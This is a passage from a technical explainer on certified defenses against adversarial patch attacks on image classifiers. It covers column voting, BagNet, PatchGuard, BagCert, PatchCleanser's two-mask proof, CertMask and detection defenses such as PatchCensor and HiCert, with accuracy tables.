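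With sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability, and the required lead has to include a margin for sampling error. Many of these methods also estimate only the winner's share and assume that all remaining votes go to a single rival. If a patch can affect 22% of the votes, it can cut the winner's lead by up to 44 points, so under this assumption the winner needs more than 72%. These methods therefore cannot certify an image where the winner has 55% and no rival has more than 4%, even though the real lead of at least 51 points is more than the patch could remove.

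With columns, the defense can classify every fragment and count the votes exactly, so there is no sampling error and the certificate is certain. Counting every column certified 57.4% of CIFAR-10 validation images, compared with 50.4% for a random sample of columns.

Exact counting also makes it easy to let a fragment abstain. Levine and Feizi count a vote for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, so one column may vote for no label or for several. The proof still holds because each affected column can change each label's total by at most one. The threshold raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, but only slightly on CIFAR-10, to 58.1%. Many columns of an MNIST image are completely black, and without the threshold the network had to assign them to some digit.

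On the CIFAR-10 test set with 5 by 5 patches, derandomized smoothing had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for interval bound propagation. Training took about 2.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 15.4 hours for bound propagation. But bound propagation certified more images on MNIST (60.4% against 52.4%), so it is weaker mainly on more complex images.

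### Small receptive fields inside a network

Running a network once per fragment repeats a lot of work, because neighboring columns overlap. A network with small receptive fields produces a vote for every fragment in a single run.

The size of a receptive field depends on the network's filters. A filter three pixels wide combines three neighboring values, and two such filters in a row make each output depend on five pixels. If one of them is only one pixel wide, the output depends on three. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the wider filters with filters one pixel wide. Its designers wanted a network whose decisions people could interpret. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), a related defense for object detectors, BagNet comes in versions with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels.

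If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighboring fields lie d pixels apart, the patch reaches at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉ grid points in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and a spacing of 8 pixels, the limit is 6 grid points in each direction. On a 224 by 224 image, the patch can therefore affect at most 36 of BagNet's 676 grid points.

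This limit alone gives no protection, because BagNet averages numerical scores and a patch could produce a score at a single grid point large enough to outweigh all the others. Xiang and colleagues found extremely large scores for the wrong label in the attack on ResNet-50. Three defenses built on small receptive fields handle such scores differently.

*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) compresses each score u to tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A patch that affects k grid points can at worst give the true label −1 and a rival +1 at each of them, putting the true label 2k behind on those points. The image is certified if the true label leads by more than 2k on the unaffected points.

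PatchGuard removes the suspicious scores instead. It sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each label, it finds the window of grid points with the highest total score, deletes the window and adds up the rest. The window is just large enough to contain every grid point that a patch could affect. The label with the highest remaining total wins.

Suppose the wrong label "speed limit 45" scores 40 in total outside the patch's window. If the attacker adds 1,000 inside it, PatchGuard deletes that window and 40 remains. If the attacker adds only 10 to avoid deletion and PatchGuard deletes a harmless window worth 15 instead, the total is 40 + 10 − 15 = 35. The deleted window always contains at least as much as the attacker's window, so a wrong label's final total can never exceed its total outside the patch. The attacker can also erase the true label's scores inside the patch, and PatchGuard then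 deletes a second window from what is left. PatchGuard certifies an image if, for every patch position, the true label still wins after losing both windows.

This works because the label of a clean image rarely depends on one small area. Xiang and colleagues deleted windows of 6 by 6 grid points at every position in ImageNette images, and only 7.3% of the images were misclassified for at least one window position, including the 4.1% that were misclassified without any deletion. Against patches covering 3% of the image, PatchGuard certified 83.0% of ImageNette images and Clipped BagNet 45.9%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Part of the difference comes from training, because only PatchGuard's network was trained for certification. PatchGuard can also count votes from columns instead of BagNet scores, which worked better on CIFAR-10.

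In BagCert, the defense of Metzen and Yatsura, each grid point votes yes or no on every label, so a single extreme score counts for no more than any other. BagCert also checks a more precise condition than Levine and Feizi's. Their rule assumes that all affected votes originally went to the winner. BagCert looks up how those fragments actually voted. For every patch position, it requires that

the winner's lead among the unaffected votes > the number of affected votes.

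Image B, with 140 votes for "stop" and 50 for "speed limit 45", had too small a lead for the simpler rule, but the more precise rule may still certify it. Suppose that of the 50 columns a patch can affect at one position, 35 vote for "stop" and 10 for "speed limit 45". The other columns then contain 105 votes for "stop" and 40 for "speed limit 45". Even if the attacker switches all 50 affected columns to "speed limit 45", "stop" wins by 105 to 90. The more precise rule certifies image B if "stop" leads by fewer than 40 votes among the affected columns at every position. This rule typically raised the certified accuracy of the same network by about three points. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k* (2025) describes Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert as attempts to rule out cases that cannot occur, and argues that such methods are still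 not precise enough.

Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network directly for certification. Their training minimizes

−min(L, M),

where L is the true label's lead over its strongest rival, divided by the number of grid points, and M is a chosen target. The network therefore gains from a larger lead up to M but not beyond it. Yes-or-no votes have no useful derivative, so the training software replaces the step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve when it computes how to adjust the network.

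BagCert's receptive fields are 7 by 7 pixels, so a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image reaches 121 of its 1,024 grid points, or 12%. BagCert had a clean accuracy of 86% and a certified accuracy of 60%. It also certified at least 40% of images against rectangles with an area of 24 pixels, whatever their proportions, including the flat ones that defeat column voting.

### Why vision transformers do better

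Salman and colleagues returned to column voting but replaced the network that classifies the columns. Earlier defenses used convolutional networks, which combine neighboring pixels with small filters. They need many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image, and those layers also process large areas of blank pixels.

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers can combine information from any two tokens, however far apart, so the top and bottom of a narrow column can interact in the first layer. These layers also learn which tokens matter for the result. Each token encodes its position, so the software can drop the blank tokens without losing the positions of the rest. Salman and colleagues found that this barely changed accuracy and saved much of the computation.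 *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen et al., 2022) uses a similar design in which attention works only within each band.

The voting rule stays the same, so any improvement comes from better votes. On CIFAR-10, the small transformer ViT-S reached a certified accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 59.0% for a ResNet-50 of similar size in the same experiment. The larger ViT-B reached 67.6%. The following table shows the main CIFAR-10 results for voting defenses and for bound propagation:

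| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing, columns | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchGuard with columns | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 86% | 60% |
| Column voting with ViT-B | 90.8% | 67.6% |

All the figures are for 5 by 5 patches, though the last row is uncertain. Salman and colleagues label their results "4 × 4", but the figures they list for older defenses match those that Xiang and colleagues published for patches covering 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5. If the label is right, the transformer was tested on smaller patches, which made the task slightly easier. Salman and colleagues also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which gave the transformer a further advantage. Comparing ViT-S with ResNet-50 is fairer,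 and the transformer's advantage there is about five points.

It is less certain that attention explains the advantage. Salman and colleagues present it as an intuition that guided their design, and Li and colleagues wrote a year later that the reason remained unclear. Training clearly matters too. Salman and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet by nearly ten points by stopping its training earlier. Li and colleagues gained about two points on ImageNet by using a transformer that had first learned to reconstruct images with most of their squares missing. This gain fits the idea that practice with incomplete images helps, although their network was also more accurate on clean images.

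### The cost of small fragments

The smaller the fragment, the fewer votes a patch can affect, but the less information each vote rests on. Levine and Feizi's validation results for MNIST, where images are 28 pixels wide and the patch is 5 by 5, show both effects:

| Column width | Lead required, out of 28 columns | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 10 | 93.2% | 47.8% |
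| 2 pixels | 12 | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| 5 pixels | 18 | 98.3% | 25.7% |
| 9 pixels | 26 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Clean accuracy rises steadily with column width. Certified accuracy peaks at two pixels, because wider columns give better votes but certification soon requires those votes to be nearly unanimous. PatchGuard shows the same pattern on ImageNette with patches covering 3% of the image. Its certified accuracy was 79.8% with receptive fields of 9 pixels, 83.0% with 17 and 82.1% with 33, while clean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 96.3%. The best fragment size depends on the images. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues could almost double the column width with no real loss of certified accuracy.

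In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues call this conflict between robustness and clean performance fundamental and "seemingly unresolvable". Better networks have reduced the conflict but not eliminated it. On CIFAR-10, an undefended BagNet is 85.4% accurate and an undefended ResNet 97.0%, so a defense built on BagNet starts more than 11 points behind ResNet. Even with ViT-B, column voting correctly classifies but cannot certify 23% of CIFAR-10 images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k* reports that masking defenses, which hide a small part of the image and classify the rest as a whole, have since overtaken voting at certifying a single label.

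## Masking the patch without knowing where it is

A defender who knew where the patch was could mask it and classify the rest of the image. Digital watermarking searches for the patch first, but attackers who knew the method got around it. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, works without locating the patch. It masks copies of the image at a fixed set of positions, one position per copy, and classifies each copy. The positions are spaced so that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. PatchCleanser then adds a second mask to find a label that the patch cannot have influenced.

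### The covering mask set

A mask is a square area in which the software overwrites every pixel with a fixed value. A set of masks M is a covering mask set for the allowed patch regions R if

for every region P in R, at least one mask in M hides every pixel of P.

Hiding most of the patch is not enough, because the attacker controls the remaining pixels completely.

PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks than the simplest covering set, which has a mask of the patch's size at every position. For a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image, that set would have 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks, far too many to run the classifier on every masked image.

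The required size follows from a single row of pixels. A mask m pixels wide that begins at pixel i covers the pixels from i to i + m − 1. A patch p pixels wide that begins at pixel j lies wholly under this mask if

i ≤ j ≤ i + m − p.

The mask therefore deals with m − p + 1 neighboring starting positions of the patch. The next mask begins s pixels further along, a distance called the stride. No starting position falls into a gap between the two masks as long as s is at most m − p + 1. The smallest mask that meets this condition has

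mask size = patch size + stride − 1, or m = p + s − 1.

Each mask then deals with exactly s starting positions. An image n pixels wide has n − p + 1 of them, so k masks per row need a stride of

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, there are 193 starting positions. Dividing by 6 and rounding up gives a stride of 33, so the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They begin at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one sits closer to its neighbor so that it ends at the edge of the image. Repeating the calculation vertically gives a grid of 6 × 6 = 36 masks, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each mask hides 8.2% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

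PatchCleanser also classifies copies with two masks. Saxena and colleagues, who use a grid of the same size on smaller images, count these copies as follows. The 36 masks form 630 different pairs, and pairing a mask with itself gives the 36 copies with a single mask, so there are 666 distinct images in all. Other grids give very different totals for the same patch:

| Masks per side | Stride | Mask size | Share of the image under one mask | Masks | Distinct images with one or two masks |
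|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 × 96 | 18.4% | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 49 | 80 × 80 | 12.8% | 16 | 136 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 36 | 666 |
| 193 | 1 | 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 37,249 | about 694 million |

All of these sets cover every possible patch position. A coarse grid saves computation but hides more of the sign, which makes it harder to classify.

### Two rounds of masking

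Given a photograph of a stop sign with no sticker on it, PatchCleanser applies each of the 36 masks to a separate copy and runs the classifier on each one. A mask may hide the letter S, a corner of the octagon or a piece of sky, but enough of the sign usually remains to recognize it. If the classifier labels all 36 copies "stop", PatchCleanser outputs "stop" and finishes.

Now suppose that someone has put a 32 by 32 sticker on the sign, beginning at column 115 and row 82 of the image. Only the mask that begins at column 99 and row 66 hides it completely. The masks to the left, to the right, above and below each hide a little less than half of it. This is the normal situation. With this grid, exactly one mask covers the patch at about 95% of all positions. In an invented but typical case, the first round might give these labels:

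- "speed limit 45" for 33 copies, in which most or all of the sticker is visible
- "yield" for two copies, in which a mask cuts through the sticker
- "stop" for the one copy in which the sticker is gone

A majority vote would output "speed limit 45". Choosing a minority label would not work either, because "yield" and "stop" are both in the minority. As Princeton CITP's *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains, one round of masking is not enough to determine which mask removed the patch.

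PatchCleanser settles this by testing every copy whose label differs from the majority. It leaves the first mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second one, and compares the resulting labels. For the first "yield" copy, one of the second masks hides the sticker, and the classifier returns to "stop". Because the labels disagree, PatchCleanser discards this copy, and it discards the other "yield" copy in the same way. In the "stop" copy, the first mask already hides the sticker, so the second masks only cover more of an ordinary stop sign. All 36 results are "stop", and PatchCleanser outputs that label. In this example, the classifier processes at most 138 distinct images, made up of the 36 single-mask copies and 102 pairs.

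A more careful attacker who knows the grid might leave "stop" as the majority label and design the sticker to produce "speed limit 45" only when a particular mask is present. The false label fails PatchCleanser's second round, which again includes the mask that hides the sticker. The attack would work if PatchCleanser accepted any dissenting label without this test.

If no dissenting label passes, as often happens on clean images, PatchCleanser outputs the majority label. For example, a mask over the middle of the stop sign might change the label to "no entry", while further masks change it again, sometimes back to "stop". PatchCleanser then discards "no entry" and outputs "stop", the label of the other 35 copies.

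The procedure can also introduce an error on a clean image. If one mask hides the only detail that distinguishes two similar objects, the classifier may give the same wrong label under every second mask. PatchCleanser then outputs that label, even though the classifier labeled 35 of the 36 single-mask copies correctly. The risk is usually small. On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the clean accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B from 99.0% to 98.7%.

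### Why the output must be correct

Write f for the ordinary classifier, D for the same classifier with PatchCleanser around it, and x ⊙ m for the image x with mask m applied. The theorem has two conditions:

1. M is a covering mask set for R.
2. On the clean image x, the classifier is right under every pair of masks: f(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for all m and m′ in M, including m = m′.

If both hold, then D(x′) = y for every attacked image x′ in A(x). Xiang and colleagues call the second condition two-mask correctness.

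For the proof, take any attacked image x′ and let P be the region of its patch. By the first condition, some mask m₀ hides all of P. The images x′ and x differ only inside P, so they become identical once m₀ is in place, and any second mask m leaves them identical. By the second condition, the classifier is right on all these images:

f(x′ ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m) = f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

Setting m = m₀ gives f(x′ ⊙ m₀) = y, so the classifier labels at least one copy in the first round correctly. PatchCleanser can produce its output in three ways.

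*All copies agree.* The copy with m₀ is among them and has the label y, so the common label is y.

*Suppose a dissenting label c, produced by first mask m, passes the second round.* Then the classifier outputs c when m is combined with any second mask, including m₀. The order of the two masks doesn't matter, so the equation above gives y for the pair m and m₀, and therefore c = y.

If PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label, that label must be y. If it were wrong, the copy with m₀, which has the label y, would be one of the dissenting copies, and PatchCleanser would have tested it. By the equation, every second mask gives y, so the copy would have passed and PatchCleanser would never have reached the fallback.

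PatchCleanser always finishes in one of these three ways, which completes the proof. The proof uses the first condition to get m₀, a mask that hides the whole patch, and the second to get the labels under m₀. For a sticker 40 pixels wide, the proof would fail at the first step, because at some positions none of the 64-pixel masks would hide all of it.

To certify a labelled test image, it is therefore enough to run the classifier on 666 masked copies of the clean image and check that it labels every copy correctly. The huge number of possible patch patterns doesn't need to be tested, because a mask that covers the patch hides whatever pattern it contains.

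The classifier itself may have no resistance to patches. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended transformer, first with 100 optimization steps at one random position and then with 200 steps at ten positions. Its accuracy was 1.7% under the first attack and 0% under the second. With PatchCleanser around the same network, accuracy was 77.2% and 69.9%. The certified accuracy on these pictures was 63.6%.

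Two-mask correctness guarantees safety, but some images that fail on a pair of masks may still be safe. Checking single masks would be easier, but the proof needs pairs to eliminate false dissenting labels. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *MRCert* that comparing the original label with the single-mask labels can reveal an attack, but recovering the right label takes a second mask.

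In the worst case, PatchCleanser has to classify all 666 images to produce one label. Xiang and colleagues also describe a shorter procedure called challenger masking. It begins with the same 36 copies and picks one at random as the candidate. It then picks a copy with a different label and applies both copies' masks to the image together. If the result matches the second copy's label, the second copy replaces the candidate, which drops out. Otherwise the second copy drops out. This continues until only one label is left.

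The copy with m₀ can never drop out on a certified image, because every pair that includes m₀ gives the label y. The final label is then y, and the certificate is unchanged. Each comparison removes one copy, so 36 + 35 = 71 runs are always enough. However, accuracy is lower on clean images that have no certificate, because a wrong label only has to hold in the comparisons its copy goes through, rather than under all 36 second masks as in the original procedure.

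### Any classifier, provided it tolerates occlusion

PatchCleanser's proof treats f as a function from images to labels, without reference to receptive fields, layers or weights, so the theorem applies to every image classifier. Unlike the voting defenses, PatchCleanser lets the classifier use all of the image except the area under one or two masks.

On CIFAR-10 with patches covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser with ViT-B had a certified accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 67.6% for column voting with ViT-B, which also had a clean accuracy about eight points lower. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 78.8% with a ResNet and 78.0% with ResMLP, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention.

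Later papers extend the same construction to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) builds on it to defend classifiers that give one image several labels. *CertVLA* (2026) applies covering masks and a second-mask check to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. To handle other patch shapes or several patches, the defender changes the mask set but not the theorem.

The theorem holds for any classifier, but a classifier that often mislabels masked images will certify few images. An image loses its certificate if the classifier mislabels even one of the 666 masked copies. If a network had a 99.9% chance of labeling each copy correctly, and the errors were independent, only 51% of images would be certified. At 99%, about one image in 800 would be. Real errors cluster on difficult images, so the losses are usually smaller, but a network's average accuracy on masked images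 is a poor predictor of how many images it can certify.

Two masks on the 6 by 6 grid can hide 16% of the image and may cover a small object entirely. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet generally rose with the size of the object. It also varied by class, with 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs but only 4% for screens and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog that resembles several related breeds.

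Training can make a network more tolerant of masking. By default, Xiang and colleagues train with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. They use two squares of 128 by 128 pixels in each 224 by 224 image, which hide more of the image than the defense's masks do. The table shows PatchCleanser's results with and without this training, for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets. SVHN consists of small photographs of house numbers, each centered on one digit.

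| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Cutout | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.3% | 97.8% | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 97.9% | 98.7% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 96.6% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| SVHN | ViT-B | 96.3% | 97.8% | 18.4% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 81.1% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
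| ImageNet | ViT-B | 83.6% | 83.9% | 59.4% | 62.1% |

On SVHN, the defended ResNet with ordinary training read 96.6% of the clean digits correctly but could certify fewer than one in a hundred. The transformer had higher certified accuracy than the ResNet in every row, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that transformers generally tolerate missing pixels better. On ImageNet, the transformer gained less than three points from Cutout, perhaps because it already handled masks fairly well.

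Random squares are often easy for the classifier, since many hide only background, but a certificate depends on the hardest pair of masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore train the classifier on masks chosen to maximize its error. Finding the worst pair for a training image would take 666 runs of the network, and training would repeat this many times for every image.

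Their method, Greedy Cutout, approximates the worst pair of masks in two steps. It first tries the 36 masks separately and keeps the one that causes the largest error. It then adds each of the other 35 masks to that one and keeps the worst combination. This takes 36 + 35 = 71 runs, and a faster variant with masks of more than one size takes 26. The greedy search can miss the worst pair if two masks do little damage separately but a lot together, for example if each hides one of two features, either of which is enough to identify the object.

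With ViT-B on ImageNet and patches covering 3% of the image, Greedy Cutout raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0% and training took much longer. The baseline is Saha and colleagues' own run of PatchCleanser with random Cutout. Xiang and colleagues had published 59.0% for the same setting, and measured against that figure the gain is 3.3 points instead of 4.2.

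Better training does not weaken the guarantee, because the certification procedure checks the newly trained f on all 666 copies. This also holds for the mask-aware training that Saxena and colleagues use for road signs, where the training masks come from the defense's own grid.

### One round with more masks

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose to drop the second round. PatchCleanser's mask set hides every possible patch at least once. CertMask hides every possible patch at least k times, with k different masks, and then takes the output from the single-mask labels alone. (Here k is the number of times that masks cover a patch, not the number of masks per row.)

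A mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide if the patch's center is inside the mask and at least p/2 pixels from both edges. The center can therefore lie anywhere in a strip M − p pixels wide. In two dimensions, the strip becomes a square with sides of M − p pixels. If every point of the image lies in k of these squares, k masks hide the patch wherever it is.

Lyu and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this. Replicated tiling lays the squares edge to edge and repeats the same layout k times. Offset tiling splits k into two factors, a × b, and places the masks closer together: a stride of (M − p)/a horizontally and (M − p)/b vertically. A mask that runs past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. For an image L pixels wide and high, offset tiling needs

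⌈aL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − p)⌉ masks.

Their main experiments use offset tiling with k = 3 × 2 = 6. For patches covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image, the masks are 48 by 48 pixels, so M − p = 16 and the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that their method's runs grow in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks. At these settings, however, their method needs 1,176 runs, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when all copies of an image agree and 666 in its worst case.

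CertMask chooses its output label by three rules. If all copies get the same label, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. The second rule is based on the idea that a successful patch changes the label of every copy except the k in which a mask hides it.

The published results are much better than PatchCleanser's. With ViT-B, Lyu and colleagues report these figures:

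| Dataset and patch area | PatchCleanser, clean | CertMask, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

On ImageNet with 2% patches, CertMask is more than ten points ahead of the best Greedy Cutout model in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, which certified 64.9%. They attribute part of CertMask's advantage to PatchCleanser's "randomized masking", but PatchCleanser places its masks on a fixed grid, with no randomness.

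CertMask has the same threat model as PatchCleanser (one patch of known size, with any content, anywhere in the image) and the same stated aim of returning the right label, but its proofs do not show that it achieves this. The paper's four theorems establish when a mask covers a patch, how many masks a single or k-fold cover needs at minimum, and how close replicated tiling comes to that minimum. None of them connects coverage to the label that the three rules produce, and the paper does not specify the test for counting an image as certified.

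Coverage alone is not enough, even if the classifier reads every masked copy of the clean stop sign correctly. Six masks hide the sticker completely, so the classifier labels those copies "stop". Suppose it also labels 34 other copies "stop" because their masks leave only a thin edge of the sticker visible, and labels the remaining 1,136 copies "speed limit 45". No label appears exactly six times, so the majority rule applies and the output is "speed limit 45". The attacker needs no special skill for this, because neighboring masks are only a few pixels apart and many of them hide almost all of the sticker.

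The rules also fail in the opposite case. If a sticker changed only six copies to "speed limit 45" and left 1,170 as "stop", the second rule would return "speed limit 45". An attacker might find it hard to change exactly six, but a certificate has to rule out the possibility. PatchCleanser rules out both cases by testing each dissenting label with a second mask.

One round of masks can still give a weaker guarantee. If the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly, no patch can give all the copies the same wrong label, because the copies that hide the patch still get the right one. A wrong output would therefore always come with conflicting labels, which could trigger a warning. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) uses single masks this way to detect attacks. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on ImageNet with 2% patches, it certified up to 74.3% of images for detection,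 close to CertMask's 75.5%.

CertMask's results for different values of k also fit this reading. With 3% patches on ImageNet, certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when masks covered each patch once, and fell to 74.0% when they covered it six times. With more masks, the classifier has to label more masked copies correctly, so a test that requires every single-mask label to be correct would produce this kind of decline. CertMask's certified figures may therefore be sound as detection rates, but they lack a proof as rates of certified recovery, so its 13-point lead over PatchCleanser on ImageNet does not yet compare the same kind of guarantee.

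## Correcting the label, raising an alarm and certifying at run time

PatchCleanser's certificate guarantees the right label even when the camera sees a patch, which researchers call certified recovery. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that no patch can cause a wrong label without also raising an alarm. Papers on both kinds of defense report "certified accuracy", but the figures measure different things.

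A detection defense returns a label f(x) for an image x and, if something looks suspicious, an alarm. A detection certificate for a clean image x with the true label y is a proof that

for every x′ in A(x), either f(x′) = y or the defense raises an alarm.

The defense does not have to find the sticker or work out what the sign really says.

### Comparing masked copies

*Minority Reports Defense* introduced the first masking defense with a certificate. For a 5 by 5 patch, it slides a 7 by 7 gray square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the masked copy at every position. Because the square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, it covers the whole patch at each position in a 3 by 3 cluster. In the simplest version, a cluster votes for a label if all nine of its copies are classified with that label, and the defense raises an alarm if clusters vote for different labels.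 A single misclassified copy of a clean image therefore causes no alarm. The full version ignores the lowest of the nine confidence scores for a label and counts a vote if the average of the other eight reaches a threshold.

Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, use a simpler rule, and so does ViP, the defense by Li and colleagues. The classifier labels the image as received, x̂, and one copy for each mask in a covering mask set M. The defense stays silent only if

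f(x̂ ⊙ m) = f(x̂) for every mask m in M.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean stop sign correctly, so f(x ⊙ m) = y for every m. Take any attacked version x′ that raises no alarm. Some mask m₀ hides the whole patch, which makes x′ and x identical under m₀. Then

f(x′) = f(x′ ⊙ m₀) = f(x ⊙ m₀) = y.

The first equality holds because there was no alarm, the second because m₀ hides the patch, and the third because the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean sign correctly. An attacked image that raises no alarm therefore gets the right label.

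With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, a detection certificate requires correct labels on 36 masked copies of an image, while a recovery certificate requires them on 666. More images therefore qualify for detection, but a defense that checks whether the labels agree also raises alarms on clean images. A paper's results depend heavily on whether it counts these false alarms as errors.

On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, *Minority Reports Defense* had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a certified accuracy of 43.8% with its strictest threshold for a vote, and 78.8% and 77.6% with a looser one. A looser threshold lets more clusters vote, which leaves fewer places where a patch could go unnoticed but produces more conflicting votes on clean images. Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet when they ran a one-mask defense with PatchCleanser's masks. It certified detection on 74.3% of images,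 but on about 60% when they set it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%. PatchCleanser certified about the same share and never raises an alarm.

PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, hides parts of the image by making a vision transformer ignore the corresponding tokens. A 32-pixel patch can touch up to three 16-pixel tokens in each direction, so each mask removes a block of 3 by 3 tokens, which can sit in 12 × 12 = 144 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Without extra training, a standard transformer had a clean accuracy of 81.8% and a certified accuracy of 67.2% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues do not count false alarms, and say that their definition of clean accuracy differs from the one in earlier work.

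PatchCensor raised an alarm on 26.5% of these clean images. Under its rule, a correctly labeled clean image avoids an alarm if and only if it has a certificate. Clean accuracy therefore drops from 81.8% to 67.2% if alarms count as errors. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues call the clean accuracy reported for ViP and two other defenses flawed for this reason.

### What a car can do with an alarm

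A detection certificate does not limit how often the alarm goes off. An attacker can disable the sign reader with a sticker that causes just one masked copy to be labeled differently from the rest. Xiang and colleagues point out that attackers can keep such a defense permanently in alarm, so it never makes a prediction. The certificate still holds because no wrong label is accepted without an alarm, but the sign reader does not identify the stop sign ahead.

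Huang and colleagues suggest that after an alarm the driver could take over or the car could act conservatively. Their experiments measure labels and alarms on collections of images, so they do not show how well either response would work. At 45 miles per hour, a car would travel about 50 meters before the driver reacted, assuming the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues used in their lane experiments. Slowing down is reasonable near a possible stop sign but can be dangerous on a motorway. If the car brakes after every alarm, a sticker that only triggers alarms may do as much harm as a false 5 km/h sign.

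The labels of the masked copies contain more information than the alarm. On an image with a detection certificate, the true label is always among them, because at least one mask hides the patch. If the copies of an attacked stop sign are labeled "speed limit 45", "yield" and "stop", the car could follow the most cautious label and stop. An attacker could exploit this policy too by adding "stop" to the labels of a harmless sign. Alternatively, the software could run PatchCleanser's second round after an alarm and treat the result as provisional. The label would then be reliable on images with a recovery certificate, and the alarm would still protect those with only a detection certificate.

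### Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

Suppose the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly except under one mask, which covers the letters and changes the label to "yield". The plain agreement rule raises an alarm on this sign and cannot certify it. An attacker can put a sticker in the area under that mask, designed so that the classifier also labels the whole image and every other masked copy "yield". The masked copies then agree, so the rule raises no alarm and the car gets the wrong label.

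*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such attacks succeed on 500 ImageNet images, using 150 optimization steps from each of 80 random starts. With 32-pixel patches, the attacks produced a wrong label without an alarm for almost every image that the plain agreement rule could not certify, so the missing certificates on this dataset mostly reflected real weaknesses.

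Their defense, HiCert, also uses the classifier's confidence in each label, a number between 0 and 1. The defender chooses a threshold τ, which has two uses:

- HiCert stays silent only if every masked copy has the same label as the whole image, with a confidence of at least τ.
- It certifies a clean test image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below τ.

The sticker cannot raise the classifier's confidence on a copy where a mask covers the sticker. Suppose τ is 0.8, and the classifier labels a clean stop sign "yield" with a confidence of 0.55 when a mask covers its letters. An attacker who puts the sticker on the letters may turn every other copy into a confident "yield", but this copy stays at 0.55, which is below τ, so HiCert raises an alarm.

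The general proof uses the copy of the image masked with m₀, the mask that hides the patch. If the classifier gives that copy the true label y, any wrong label for the whole image differs from it, and HiCert raises an alarm. If the classifier gives the copy a wrong label, it does so with confidence below τ when the image is certified. The copy's label then either differs from the whole image's label or matches it with confidence below τ, and HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

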